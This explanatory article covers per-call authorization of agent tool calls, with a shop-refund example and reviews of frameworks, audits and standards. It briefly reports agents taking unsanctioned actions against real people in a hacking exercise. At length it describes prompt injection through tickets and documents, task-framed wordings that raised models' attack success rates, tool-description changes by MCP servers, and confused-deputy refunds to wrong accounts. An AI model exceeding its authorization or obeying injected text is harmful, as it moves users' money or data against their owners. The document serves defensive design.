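# Policy enforcement between language models and tools in agent orchestration frameworks

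## From model output to executed action

A large language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a program that connects such a model to tools, which are ordinary functions that search a database, send an email or move money. When the model's output contains a call to one of these functions, the program runs that function. Orchestration frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) give developers ready-made code for sending the prompts, reading the replies, running the tools and keeping the history.

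Policy enforcement here means checking, after the model replies and before the tool runs, whether this agent may make this call with these values for this user and task. By default, many frameworks check only that the tool exists and that its arguments have the right form. That may be enough for a developer working alone with harmless tools, but not once the same code handles strangers' messages and other people's money.

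For example, an online shop's support staff might work with an agent that has three tools. One reads customers' tickets, one issues refunds, and one changes the payout account, the bank account that receives the shop's takings. A customer writes in about a broken lamp, and an employee opens the ticket and asks the agent to deal with it.

### One call through the loop

The framework first assembles the model's input. This contains standing instructions from the merchant's developers (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. The model replies with a message for the employee or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. After reading the ticket, the model might return this:

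```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "amount": 40}}
```

The dispatcher, the framework code that receives tool calls, looks up `issue_refund` among the registered tools and checks that the order number is a string and the amount a number. It then runs the function with whatever credentials the merchant gave it. Money moves only at this step. The function's return value goes into the model's context, and the loop repeats until the model replies with a message instead of a call.

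Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write this loop as two steps. The action at step $t$ is a sample from the model $f$:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ the record of earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ the memory that persists between sessions. Running the action $a_t$ changes the outside world $E$ and returns an observation: $(E_t, obs_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t)$. The dispatcher operates after the model outputs $a_t$ and before the action runs.

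Its type check is insufficient because it reads only $a_t$. Siu and colleagues treat security as a relation between an action and its context, which also includes which sources have authenticated themselves and who may access what. In their example, a request to delete a file has the same wording whether the user wants to clean up or an outsider wants the data gone. Similarly, the refund above is right if order 4471 belongs to the customer who opened the ticket and the lamp cost 40 dollars, but the same JSON is wrong if the order belongs to someone else.

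Larger systems put more model calls ahead of the dispatcher. A planner breaks the job into steps before any tool runs, and a router picks the agent or set of tools that will handle a request. There may also be sub-agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) describes hierarchies in which a higher-level agent splits a task and hands the parts to specialists. The merchant's router might send the lamp ticket to a refunds sub-agent with its own loop and dispatcher. All these components affect which call reaches a dispatcher, but none of them establishes that the customer is owed a refund.

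Tools can also run outside the agent's program. Through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), agents discover and call tools on separate servers. Its main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post announcing the July 28, 2026 version. A client sends a `tools/call` request with a name and arguments, much like the refund call above. Since that version, the protocol has kept no session, so each request carries the client's identity. Each request also repeats the tool's name in an HTTP header, which lets a gateway authorize a call without reading the body. A gateway that reads only headers can block all calls to `issue_refund`, but it cannot distinguish a $40 refund from a $4,000 one because the arguments are in the body.

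Tools in MCP are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification also warns that a human who can deny calls "SHOULD" always be in the loop. In internet standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation and MUST marks a requirement, so a client can leave the human out and still conform.

### What an outsider can write

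Siu and colleagues divide the sources of an agent's input into authenticated ones, such as a logged-in user, and unauthenticated ones, such as web pages and outside files. The support agent's input sources divide as follows:

| Input to the model | Who writes it | Can an outsider write it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The merchant's developers | No |
| Tool descriptions | The developers, or whoever runs an outside MCP server | Only through an outside server |
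| The employee's request | A logged-in employee | No |
| Ticket text and attachments | Anyone who can open a ticket | Yes |
| Result of a refund | The payment system, including names and notes that customers typed | In part |
| Memory of earlier sessions | The agent, from earlier tickets | Indirectly |

The last two rows are easy to misjudge. The merchant owns the payment system, but a delivery note in the system's reply may come from a stranger. Siu and colleagues allow an input to have several sources, which this reply requires. Memory is even harder to judge, because a summary of last week's ticket looks like the agent's own note even when every fact in it came from the customer.

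### Prompt injection, and what a rule in the prompt is worth

Prompt injection is text in a message, document or tool result that the model follows as an instruction although its author has no authority to give one. For example, a ticket contains an instruction to change the payout account, and the agent changes it. The author's authority matters more than where the text appears. Siu and colleagues criticise an earlier definition that counted any instruction inside data as an attack, since some such instructions are legitimate. For instance, an employee might ask for a refund in an internal note on the ticket, and the agent ought to follow that instruction.

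In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes prompt injection to the way models process text. SQL injection is an older flaw in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never interprets data as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Filters, training and markers around untrusted text can make an attack harder, but David C argues that they try to add a distinction the technology lacks, and that prompt injection may never be completely cured. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first in its list for applications built on language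 models, and has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

Developers often write rules into the system prompt, for example that the agent must never change the payout account just because a customer asks for it in a ticket. Such a rule makes the forbidden call less likely, perhaps much less likely, but the model can still produce it, because the output is sampled and the customer's words are part of the same input. If that happens, the dispatcher runs the call, because the dispatcher's code contains no such rule. Enforcing the rule requires code outside the model that stops the call whatever the model has produced, and David C recommends that designers put their effort into safeguards of this kind.

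Agents can also overstep with no attacker present. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. The agents had open internet access, and misuse filters were off.

### The confused deputy

The underlying flaw is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

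Every check passed, because the file name was valid and the compiler had the right to write there. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's, and no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Tymshare's engineers first added a system call for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file without already holding that capability.

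A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The support agent closely fits this description because it holds the merchant's power over refunds and the payout account, yet takes names and numbers from customers who have neither power. In one respect it is more exposed than the compiler. The Tymshare user could supply only a file name, and fixed code determined what happened to it, whereas a customer's text can influence both which tool the model calls and the values it fills in. This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and why the advice is to assume that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to the agent's tools.

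David C also relays a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule works very well for the payout account. No customer may change the account, so an agent that has read a customer's ticket should lose access to the tool that changes it. The rule is too restrictive for refunds. Customers may not issue refunds either, but the merchant bought the agent to issue them in response to tickets. A person or a system therefore has to decide on each refund.

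### Who enforces and who decides

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out two principles that apply to that decision. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. If answering tickets never involves the payout account, the merchant can leave the tool for that account out of the agent's list. Choosing which tools an agent can see and name is called tool exposure. Complete mediation means that every access to a protected resource must pass a check. For the merchant, this includes calls from sub-agents, retries after errors, and access by any script that can reach the payment service with the same credentials.

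The remaining check is per-call authorization, which determines whether this user and this task permit this call with these argument values. Access-control systems commonly split this work between two components. The policy enforcement point (PEP) intercepts the call, and the policy decision point (PDP) evaluates the policy and returns a decision. The PEP then allows, blocks or holds the call accordingly. The PEP can sit in the framework, at a gateway or next to the tool.

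*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group, defines the messages between the PEP and the PDP. The PEP sends a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, a context, and the PDP answers true or false. For the lamp refund, the subject could be the employee, the action `issue_refund` with an amount of 40, the resource order 4471, and the context the ticket number. A policy could then require that the order belong to the customer on the ticket and that the amount not exceed the price. If the answer is false, the call must not go forward. An error in evaluating a single request also defaults to false, so the check fails closed. The standard has no answer for "hold", and the closest option is a refusal with a demand for stronger authentication.

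Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of an authorization a principal and treat it as the unit of accountability. At least three principals could be the subject of an agent's call: the employee, the agent and the merchant. If the merchant enters the agent as the subject and gives it broad rights, the PDP will approve the payout change for the same reason that Tymshare's operating system opened the billing file.

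The PDP also needs to receive the argument values. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), a February draft, defines a standard mapping from MCP tool calls, including their parameters, to the four AuthZEN fields. An MCP gateway or server could then consult a PDP before it runs the tool. By the end of July, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) presented the mapping as a framework for any API or protocol.

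### How much research covers this step

Security researchers have mostly studied other parts of the agent. Hossain and colleagues screened 743 records, kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, and sorted the flaws those papers covered into four layers: perception (what the agent takes in), brain (reasoning and planning), action (running tools and code) and interaction (exchanges with other agents, memory and the environment). Perception-layer flaws, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, appear in 56 of the papers, or 66%. Action-layer flaws, including tool misuse and code injection, appear in four, or 4.7%.

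The figure of four is hard to reconcile with the review's own taxonomy, which cites nine different papers under action-layer flaws, though even nine would be only about a tenth of the total. Hossain and colleagues attribute the imbalance more to convenience than to risk. Attacking a prompt requires only access to a model, whereas studying the action layer requires a working agent with realistic tools. They also count 47 papers mainly about attacks and 12 mainly about defences. Among methods for detecting attacks at run time, they found none that directly addresses execution-level anomalies. Their search covered work through December 2025, before either version of the AuthZEN mapping appeared.

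## Tool selection without per-call authorization

Suppose the shop's refund tool also takes an account number, for customers whose old card no longer works. The agent reads the ticket about the lamp, and the model returns this call:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "amount": 40, "account": "acct_8812"}}
```

If an agent calls `issue_refund` with the correct order (4471) and amount (40 dollars), but with an account (`acct_8812`) that belongs to someone who has never bought anything from the shop, the framework's usual controls allow the call. The merchant has exposed the tool because the agent needs it for its work, and the account number passes the type check because it is a string, as the tool's definition requires. Only per-call authorization would stop the refund, by looking up who placed order 4471 and comparing that customer's account with the one in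 the call.

Type checks can do a little of this authorization. A schema, the formal description of a tool's arguments, can cap an amount or list the permitted values of a field. A merchant with a single bank account could put that account's number in the payout tool's schema, and the type check would reject every other number. But developers normally fix a schema when they register the tool, so it is the same for every employee, customer and ticket. Whether `acct_8812` is the right account depends on who placed the order, and only the shop's records contain that information.

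### What three dispatchers check

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (June 2026) searched three agent stacks for code that compares a call's argument values with a policy after the model has emitted the call, and refuses the call if they do not match. The audit covers LangChain and LangGraph, which come from the same company; LlamaIndex, another open-source agent framework; and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic recorded the exact version of each, and none of the three has such code by default.

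In LangChain's older agent loop, the dispatcher takes the tool's name from the model's reply, finds it in a table and runs the tool. LangGraph's `ToolNode` does the same with a table called `tools_by_name`. Shared code usually validates the form of the input, but no step between that validation and the tool checks the call against a policy. Developers can attach callbacks, which are functions the framework runs at moments such as the start of a tool, but a callback cannot block the call through its return value.

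LlamaIndex's dispatcher checks that the tool name exists, then calls the tool with whatever arguments the model supplied. If the name doesn't exist, the model receives a "tool not found" result and the loop continues without raising a security event. A person can approve a call only if the tool's developer wrote an approval step into it.

The Stripe toolkit handles money most directly of the three. Developers can usefully limit an agent by listing the kinds of action it may take and by giving it a Stripe key that works only for certain operations. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the model's values for the amount, currency, customer and payment. A key that permits refunds permits them whether or not the shop owes them. Stripe also runs a remote MCP server whose internals are not public, so further checks may exist there.

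Because reading source code can miss a check in an unexpected place, Mellafe Zuvic also ran LangChain's normal dispatch on a mock merchant system. The test used a fixed output to simulate a model that had followed an injected instruction to move the shop's payouts to an outsider's account. The account changed, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. ScopeGate, a control that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to fill the gap, blocked the same call. Having published a fix, Mellafe Zuvic has a reason to find the problem, but anyone can repeat the audit because the code is public and the versions are fixed. The audit does not cover CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's ADK, and later releases of the audited software may behave differently.

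Mellafe Zuvic does not claim any CVEs (identifiers for publicly recognised vulnerabilities) in the audit, and treats the missing check as a documented design choice that leaves authorization to the developer who builds an application on the framework.

### How often models propose such calls

The gap matters partly because models sometimes propose unauthorized calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports sandbox tests of 27 models in which injected text asked for something the user had not authorized. An attack counted as successful if the model issued the unauthorized call or reproduced a planted marker. The average success rate was 0.603 for twelve cheaper models of the kind suited to high-volume work and 0.189 for fifteen flagship models.

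These rates measure attempts, because the test harness blocked every real effect. They do not directly estimate how often a deployed agent would lose money, which also depends on the dispatcher and the payment service. Both tiers contain high outliers, and rates vary widely between models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air made the attempt in every trial, GLM-5.2 in 8.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none. The tier averages also lack paired confidence intervals, which would show how much the difference between tiers could vary by chance when both face the same cases. Mellafe Zuvic sorted the models by price and suitability, and does not know which of them any vendor runs in production.

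Separate runs gave each model the same forbidden request in two wordings, one crude and one that presented the action as necessary for the user's task. With the second wording, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28.3% to 100%, Gemma 3 12B's from zero to 57.1% and Mistral Large's from 2.7% to 45.9%. So a model that looks safe when tested with crude attacks may fail badly against better ones. All the cases in these runs came from one author's collection, reached the model by one route and lasted a single turn.

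A low rate of unauthorized calls can also mean that a model is bad at calling tools. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model based on Llama, attempted fewer unauthorized calls in Spanish under the task-like wording, 4% against 24%. Mellafe Zuvic says the model may resist better in Spanish, or it may have had trouble with the text format the test used instead of native tool calls.

Some of the flagship results are very good, and a merchant might reasonably ask whether buying a better model is enough. For a shop that accepts tickets from anyone, a small rate per ticket still adds up. If each of ten malicious tickets independently had an 8.7% chance of producing an unauthorized call, the chance of at least one would be

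$$1-(1-0.087)^{10}\approx 0.60$$

Real tickets are not independent, and an 8.7% rate on one collection of attacks may not hold for another, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, a dispatcher without per-call authorization would run that one call like any other.

### Six experiments in four frameworks

Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, built and tested complete, equivalent agents in LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, an open-source agent system with persistent sessions. All ran on GPT-4o mini, so that differences between models would not affect the comparison, but each framework kept its own way of routing calls and storing state. The attacker can write instructions, documents and files, but has no stolen credentials or control of the host machine. An attack counts as a success only if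 the forbidden effect occurs.

Six of the twelve experiments concern what an agent does with its own tools. The others deal with memory, encoded instructions and work passed between agents.

| Experiment | Task | Forbidden action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2: injected instruction, in the request (E1) or in a document (E2) | Summarise a status report | Read a secret file | Agents in LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw read it under one of four wordings; AutoGen's never did |
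| E3: chained tools | Summarise a deployment report | Read a secret, encode it and write it to a file | Agents in all four frameworks read the secret; the later steps varied |
| E4: shell commands | Describe the contents of a directory | Delete the directory | No deletion in any framework |
| E6: redirected link | Read a report through a link | Read a private file outside the permitted folder | Agents in all four frameworks read it |
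| E7: listed file path | Fetch the attachments in a manifest | Fetch a file outside the job's folder | Controls blocked it in all four frameworks |

The agents in E1 and E2 had a tool for reading the secret file, which the summary did not require, and their instructions prohibited unnecessary use of sensitive tools. Three wordings failed everywhere, while the one that worked presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary. That wording resembles the one that raised the rates in Mellafe Zuvic's runs. GPT-4o mini had a rate of 100% in those runs, so its resistance to the other three wordings in E1 and E2 probably does not indicate general robustness.

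None of the agents in E1 and E2 put the secret into its final reply, so a developer who tested only the replies would have seen a normal summary and missed that three of the four agents had opened the file. AutoGen did better, but Lazer and colleagues report a single verdict for each wording, not a rate. They also do not establish whether the shared model or the frameworks account for the behaviour, so it would be a mistake to choose AutoGen on this basis.

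In E3, the agent combined tools that it was able to use individually. Lazer and colleagues correctly conclude that access to individual tools does not authorize every way of combining them. However, the primary violation in E3 was the first step, when the agent read a file that it did not need for the summary. Checking that call against the file's path and the current task would have been enough to stop it.

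The E6 agents did check the path, but the link led to a permitted file when the check approved it and to a private file by the time the agent read it. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. In all three versions, the read relied on a stored result. The LangChain version kept the approval in the tool's state, the LangGraph version kept it in the graph's state, and in AutoGen one agent passed a validation record to another. Lazer and colleagues recommend enforcing authorization at the point of access instead. The shop can have the same problem without an attacker. If the system confirms at nine that the lamp is refundable, and a colleague refunds it at ten, the agent's call at eleven needs a fresh check.

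E4 and E7 show that configured controls can work. In E4, the LangChain agent followed the malicious instructions and proposed the shell commands, but an approval step that the researchers had set up interrupted it before the commands reached the host. The models in the other three frameworks did not follow the instructions, so the test does not show whether any control in those frameworks would have stopped an attempt.

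For E7, code in the LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen versions resolved each path to its true location and compared it with the permitted folder, while the OpenClaw version relied on a sandbox. All four kept the agent from accessing the private file and still let it process the legitimate attachments. Lazer and colleagues stress that the protected configurations included checks written for the application, so the results apply to those configurations and not to the frameworks by themselves.

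### Narrowing the tool list to the task

E1 and E2 also suggest a simple measure, which is to give each agent only the tools for its task. If the summarising agent had been limited in this way, a call to the secret-file tool would have failed at the name lookup, whatever the model had written. In the shop, the tool for the payout account could be made available only in a separate task that finance staff start themselves. Lazer and colleagues did not run E1 and E2 with the extra tool removed, so they did not measure how much this would help or how often a shorter list would leave out a tool the agent needed.

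The shorter list has to apply to the dispatcher's table as well as to the descriptions the model reads. If developers remove only a tool's description, a call that names the tool can still run. The choice of tools also must not depend on text that an outsider can write. Mellafe Zuvic calls it circular for a model to define the scope of its own calls, because the same injection that corrupts the call could corrupt the scope. The same objection applies to a model that reads a ticket and then picks its own tools. It is safer for ordinary code to set the list before the agent opens the ticket, for example based on the queue the employee is working in.

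Narrowing does nothing for the refund to `acct_8812`, since answering the ticket really does require the refund tool.

### Misleading descriptions and accidental tools

A model chooses among tools by reading their descriptions, so a tool list with the right names can still mislead it. Descriptions from an outside MCP server are untrusted text, and the server's operator can change them later. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a server, once connected, changed the description of its harmless-looking tool. The new description altered how the agent used a different tool that the user had already approved.

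The user approved the tool in general but not the values in later calls, and nothing prompted the user to look again when the other description changed. A client could store the reviewed description and withhold the tool whenever the text differs, but this would not help if the description was misleading from the beginning. Per-call authorization avoids this weakness because it checks the call's arguments against the merchant's policy and records and does not use the description.

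Developers can also expose a function by mistake. Microsoft reports such a case in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework, where developers use the label `KernelFunction` to mark the functions that a model may call. In the .NET version, the helper function `DownloadFileAsync` had this label by accident, so the framework offered it to the model as a tool. The function copies files out of an isolated sandbox onto the machine that runs the agent, and it takes the destination as an argument. No check limited the destination, and a type check could not help because any path is a valid string.

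In version 1.71.0, Microsoft removed the label so that the model can no longer call the function. The same version also checks that the path is within permitted folders when developers call the function from their own code. This kind of mistake is easy to miss in code review because the label is a single line and the function itself works as intended. Developers are much more likely to notice it if they print the list of tools the agent actually receives and compare it with the intended list.

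### Bugs that a policy would not fix

Unlike the first flaw, the second that Microsoft describes in Semantic Kernel involves a tool the developers meant to expose. The tool searched a collection of records, and in Microsoft's demonstration it looked up hotels by city. By default, the Python version of Semantic Kernel inserted the model's search value into a line of Python code and ran it. A filter rejected certain dangerous names, but its list was incomplete. The fix in version 1.39.4 allows only listed expression types and functions, and further restricts names and attributes.

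An authorization rule would probably have allowed this call. Anyone may search for a hotel in any city, and few merchants would think to write a rule about it. The defect was in how the framework handled the value after the call had begun.

Most of the flaws that the security company Check Point reported in agent frameworks in 2026 are also ordinary software bugs. According to *Black Hat 2026* (2026), two of its researchers, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal, presented them at the Black Hat conference on August 5, in a talk whose title begins *No Tools Required*. Sources differ on the number of flaws. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), which draws on The Register's account of the briefing, reports eleven disclosed vulnerabilities across LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's ADK. In Claroty's podcast episode *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*,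 Tal gives totals of 21 reported findings and 12 CVEs. His count of findings seems to include work on Cloudflare's Code Mode, which would explain part of the difference but not the number of CVEs, because Cloudflare issued none.

Programmers have known about these types of bugs for decades. They include path traversal, in which a file name leads outside the permitted folder, and insecure deserialization, in which loading saved data can run code hidden in it. Claroty's guest was surprised to find insecure deserialization repeatedly, in more than one framework. Tal says most of the bugs were simple to fix because the code lacked a check or contained a wrong calculation.

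LangGraph, for example, saves an agent's progress after each step through a component called a checkpointer. The security company Check Point found an SQL injection flaw in the search filter of the checkpointer for SQLite databases. A separate flaw allowed saved data to run code when LangGraph loaded it. Together, the flaws could give an attacker control of the server, but only if an application used an affected checkpointer and let users influence the filter. LangChain's managed service uses another database and was not vulnerable to this combined attack. The fixes are in `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 and `langgraph` 1.0.10, and version 1.0.2 of the Redis checkpointer fixes a related flaw.

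A missing policy and a bug of this sort need different fixes. A LangGraph update removes the database flaw for every shop that installs it, but the updated framework will still send the lamp refund to `acct_8812` unless someone has written a rule against it. A shop with excellent refund rules and an old checkpointer might still lose control of its server. An attacker who can run code there can read the agent's credentials and use them to issue the refund directly, bypassing the dispatcher and any check attached to it.

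Teams also need to learn that a fix exists. According to *The Runtime Is the Bug*, the flaws in Google's ADK and Microsoft Agent Framework had no CVE numbers as of August 6. Microsoft said this was because its framework had not yet reached general release. A team that tracks vulnerabilities only by CVE number would have missed both flaws, though vendors' advisories can carry the same information.

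### The frameworks' reply

The makers of these frameworks can fairly say that they never promised to authorize tool calls. They cannot write the shop's refund policy because they cannot see its orders and do not know what it owes its customers. A framework that denied every call until someone supplied a policy would also inconvenience a developer testing a weather tool on a laptop.

The frameworks do provide places to put a policy. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes middleware, optional code that runs between the framework's normal steps, which checks each tool call against a configurable policy and can pause the agent until a person approves, edits or rejects the call. According to LangChain's reference pages, this middleware acts after the model replies and before the tool runs, which is early enough to stop a refund. Lazer and colleagues list comparable mechanisms in the other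 frameworks they cover, such as interrupts in LangGraph, approvals in AutoGen and layered tool policies in OpenClaw. The interrupted shell commands in E4 are evidence that this kind of approval step can work.

LangChain also states which security work it leaves to developers. Its *Security policy* tells them to limit permissions to what the application needs, for example with read-only credentials or a sandbox. Its *Responsible Disclosure* page excludes problems that affect only LangChain's users and do not come from a vulnerability under LangChain's control. LangChain's programme for open-source code generally excludes findings that appear only in "unusual or deliberately insecure setups". A report that a support agent paid the wrong account because its developer had exposed the refund tool without any rule would probably not qualify.

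This is a reasonable position on who should write the policy, but a less convincing defence of the defaults. The middleware is optional. In the example on LangChain's reference page, the developer names the tools that require approval, and automatically approved tools run immediately. If the shop later adds a tool for store credit, somebody has to remember to add it to that list. When the middleware pauses a refund, the employee still has to notice that `acct_8812` is not the customer's account. Code with access to the order records could easily make this check, which is tedious for a person.

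A per-call decision also depends on who the user is, but according to Check Point, a self-hosted LangGraph server comes without built-in authentication. Check Point therefore advises developers to put a gateway or reverse proxy, a server that screens incoming requests, in front of it. Without that step, a refund rule could refer to "the employee handling this ticket", but the system could not reliably identify that employee.

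A framework could let the merchant decide what the policy says but refuse to run tools that move money or delete data until a developer has registered a rule for them. This wouldn't affect the developer with the weather tool, and the shop's developers would discover the missing rule during testing. In the versions that Mellafe Zuvic audited, a refund tool registered without a rule still runs, including for `acct_8812`.

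## Where an enforcement point can sit

A policy enforcement point (PEP) needs the facts that the refund rule refers to, and it must sit where every refund passes through it. These needs conflict. Code near the model has the ticket and the employee's request, but other code can easily bypass it. The payment service can refuse any refund, but it usually receives only a key and a few values. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for six placements, based on a review of 89 sources. Its ratings are judgments from the literature, not measurements.

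### Six placements

A guard beside the model examines each tool call as the model returns it. It has the tool's name and arguments and can reject the call before the dispatcher runs anything, but it usually has no access to the shop's records. It also never receives calls from elsewhere, such as those from a sub-agent with its own loop. Because the guard needs only the model's output, a team can often move it to another framework with small changes.

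An orchestrator guard runs inside the framework's loop and has much more context, including the plan, earlier tool results and calls to sub-agents, so it can stop a step because of what came before. It is also the placement most closely tied to one framework, and an agent built with a different framework bypasses it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) develops this placement furthest, with seven points in the loop where a control could intervene, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Tallam measured the core of the policy engine but has not yet evaluated the whole design with a live agent.

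A tool adapter is a wrapper around a single tool. The developer who writes it knows what the arguments mean, so the adapter is a natural place to check an account number against an order. It can refuse to run the tool, but it cannot control side effects hidden inside the tool's code, and any program that contacts the payment service directly bypasses it. Developers can usually move the checking code to another framework.

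A tool server or gateway runs outside the agent's process and covers every agent that connects through it, whatever framework the agent uses. It can refuse a call based on the tool, the arguments and the caller's token. It may lack the information to determine which task a call belongs to or whether third-party text influenced the call. Direct connections to the underlying service bypass it.

An operating-system sandbox restricts the files, network addresses and processes that a program can use, and it works with any framework. It can stop an agent from wiping a disk, but it cannot determine whether a customer is owed money. It also has no effect on tools that run on other machines.

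Finally, the service that performs the action can check the request. This check covers every caller, including scripts unrelated to the agent, and does not depend on a framework. However, it often identifies only the credential holder. Surapani and colleagues give the example of Amazon Bedrock Agents, where every call passes through a permission check on the agent's role, but the check receives no record of the person the agent is acting for.

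The table follows the 40-dollar refund to `acct_8812`, the account that does not belong to the customer, through all six placements.

| Placement | Information available | Likely result | How a refund could avoid the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name, order, amount and account | Passes, unless the guard can look up the order | A sub-agent requests it in its own loop |
| Orchestrator | The same, plus the ticket and earlier steps | The guard can hold it because the account number came from ticket text | An agent in another framework requests it |
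| Tool adapter | The arguments, and the order records if the developer connects them | With the records, the adapter blocks it | Other code calls the payment service directly |
| Gateway | The arguments, and the employee's identity if the token carries it | Passes, unless the PDP has the order records | A program with a payment key connects directly |
| Sandbox | A connection to the payment service | The sandbox can block all refunds or none | The refund tool runs on another machine |
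| Payment service | A valid key, the amount and the account | Passes if the key allows refunds to any account | Only by paying through a different service |

Given the orchestrator's result, holding such a refund for a person to review makes more sense than blocking it, because a genuine customer with a new bank account would also write the account number in the ticket.

Surapani and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which text in a calendar invitation leads an assistant to propose emailing salary data to an outsider. A gateway at the email service receives only a valid token and an external address, so it must either allow the message or block all external mail. A guard in the orchestrator can trace the request to the invitation, but only the email service can refuse a call that bypasses the orchestrator. They therefore recommend combining placements. They argue from the design of each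 placement and did not build and attack the six versions.

The shop would probably get most of the benefit by running the refund rule in an adapter or gateway that can read the order records, and by ensuring that no other program holds a payment key that can issue refunds.

### Hooks, proxies and gateways

An in-process hook is a function that the framework calls at a fixed point in its loop. When the model returns the refund call, the dispatcher passes it to the hook before running the tool. The hook evaluates the rule itself or sends a request to a PDP. If the decision is to allow the call, the dispatcher runs the tool. Otherwise the hook returns a refusal in place of the tool's result, and the model can output a message telling the employee that the refund did not go through. LangChain's approval middleware acts at the same point, before the tool runs.

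Hooks are quick to add, but a hook shares a process and credentials with the agent, so other code in that process can call the refund function without going through the hook. A shop with agents in LangGraph and CrewAI also has to write and maintain a separate version for each. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about framework callbacks and hooks in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, although their company, SuperAgentX AI, is proposing its own policy layer as the alternative.

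A local proxy is a separate program on the agent's machine. The developer gives the agent the proxy's address instead of the tool server's. The agent sends its `tools/call` request to the proxy, which reads the name and arguments and consults the PDP. If the PDP approves, the proxy forwards the request over its own connection and passes the result back. A local proxy works with any framework that supports the protocol. But the agent can bypass it if the agent still has the tool server's address and a credential the server accepts.

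*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) addresses this weakness by having the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy. It uses mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates, so a server can reject an agent that connects directly. The proxy checks each call against a mandate, a signed document that states which tools the agent may use, with what argument limits, for how long and on whose behalf. It then permits the call, denies it or sends it to a person. The proxy denies the call if the mandate is missing, the signature is invalid or the tool is unknown, and no language model takes part in the decision.

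Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi has published a plan for measuring it but no results. The certificate check protects only the tool server, so an old script with its own payment key can issue refunds without contacting that server.

A central gateway is a proxy that many agents share. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway is a deployed example, and its policy feature became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Based on AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, a refund call would go through it like this:

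1. The agent sends the call to the gateway with an access token from the shop's identity provider.
2. The gateway checks that the token comes from an approved application and is meant for this gateway.
3. A policy engine evaluates the call against rules in Cedar, a policy language that the next section explains. The rules can refer to the employee's role, the arguments and the time of day.
4. If a rule permits the call and none forbids it, the gateway contacts the refund tool with credentials that it holds for that tool. Otherwise it blocks the call.

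The shop's security staff can change the rules without editing the agent's code, but the rules still have to cover every value that matters. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule for a refund tool that lets only a user named John issue refunds, up to $500. If John were handling the lamp ticket, this rule would allow the refund to `acct_8812` because it does not check the account.

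The gateway also checks only what passes through it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the feature as covering agent traffic through AgentCore gateways. The shop therefore needs to store the payment key in the gateway's outbound settings and delete it from the agent's environment, so that the agent can't use the key to bypass the gateway. A gateway outage would then stop refunds from every agent, because they would have no other route.

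### What AuthZEN standardizes

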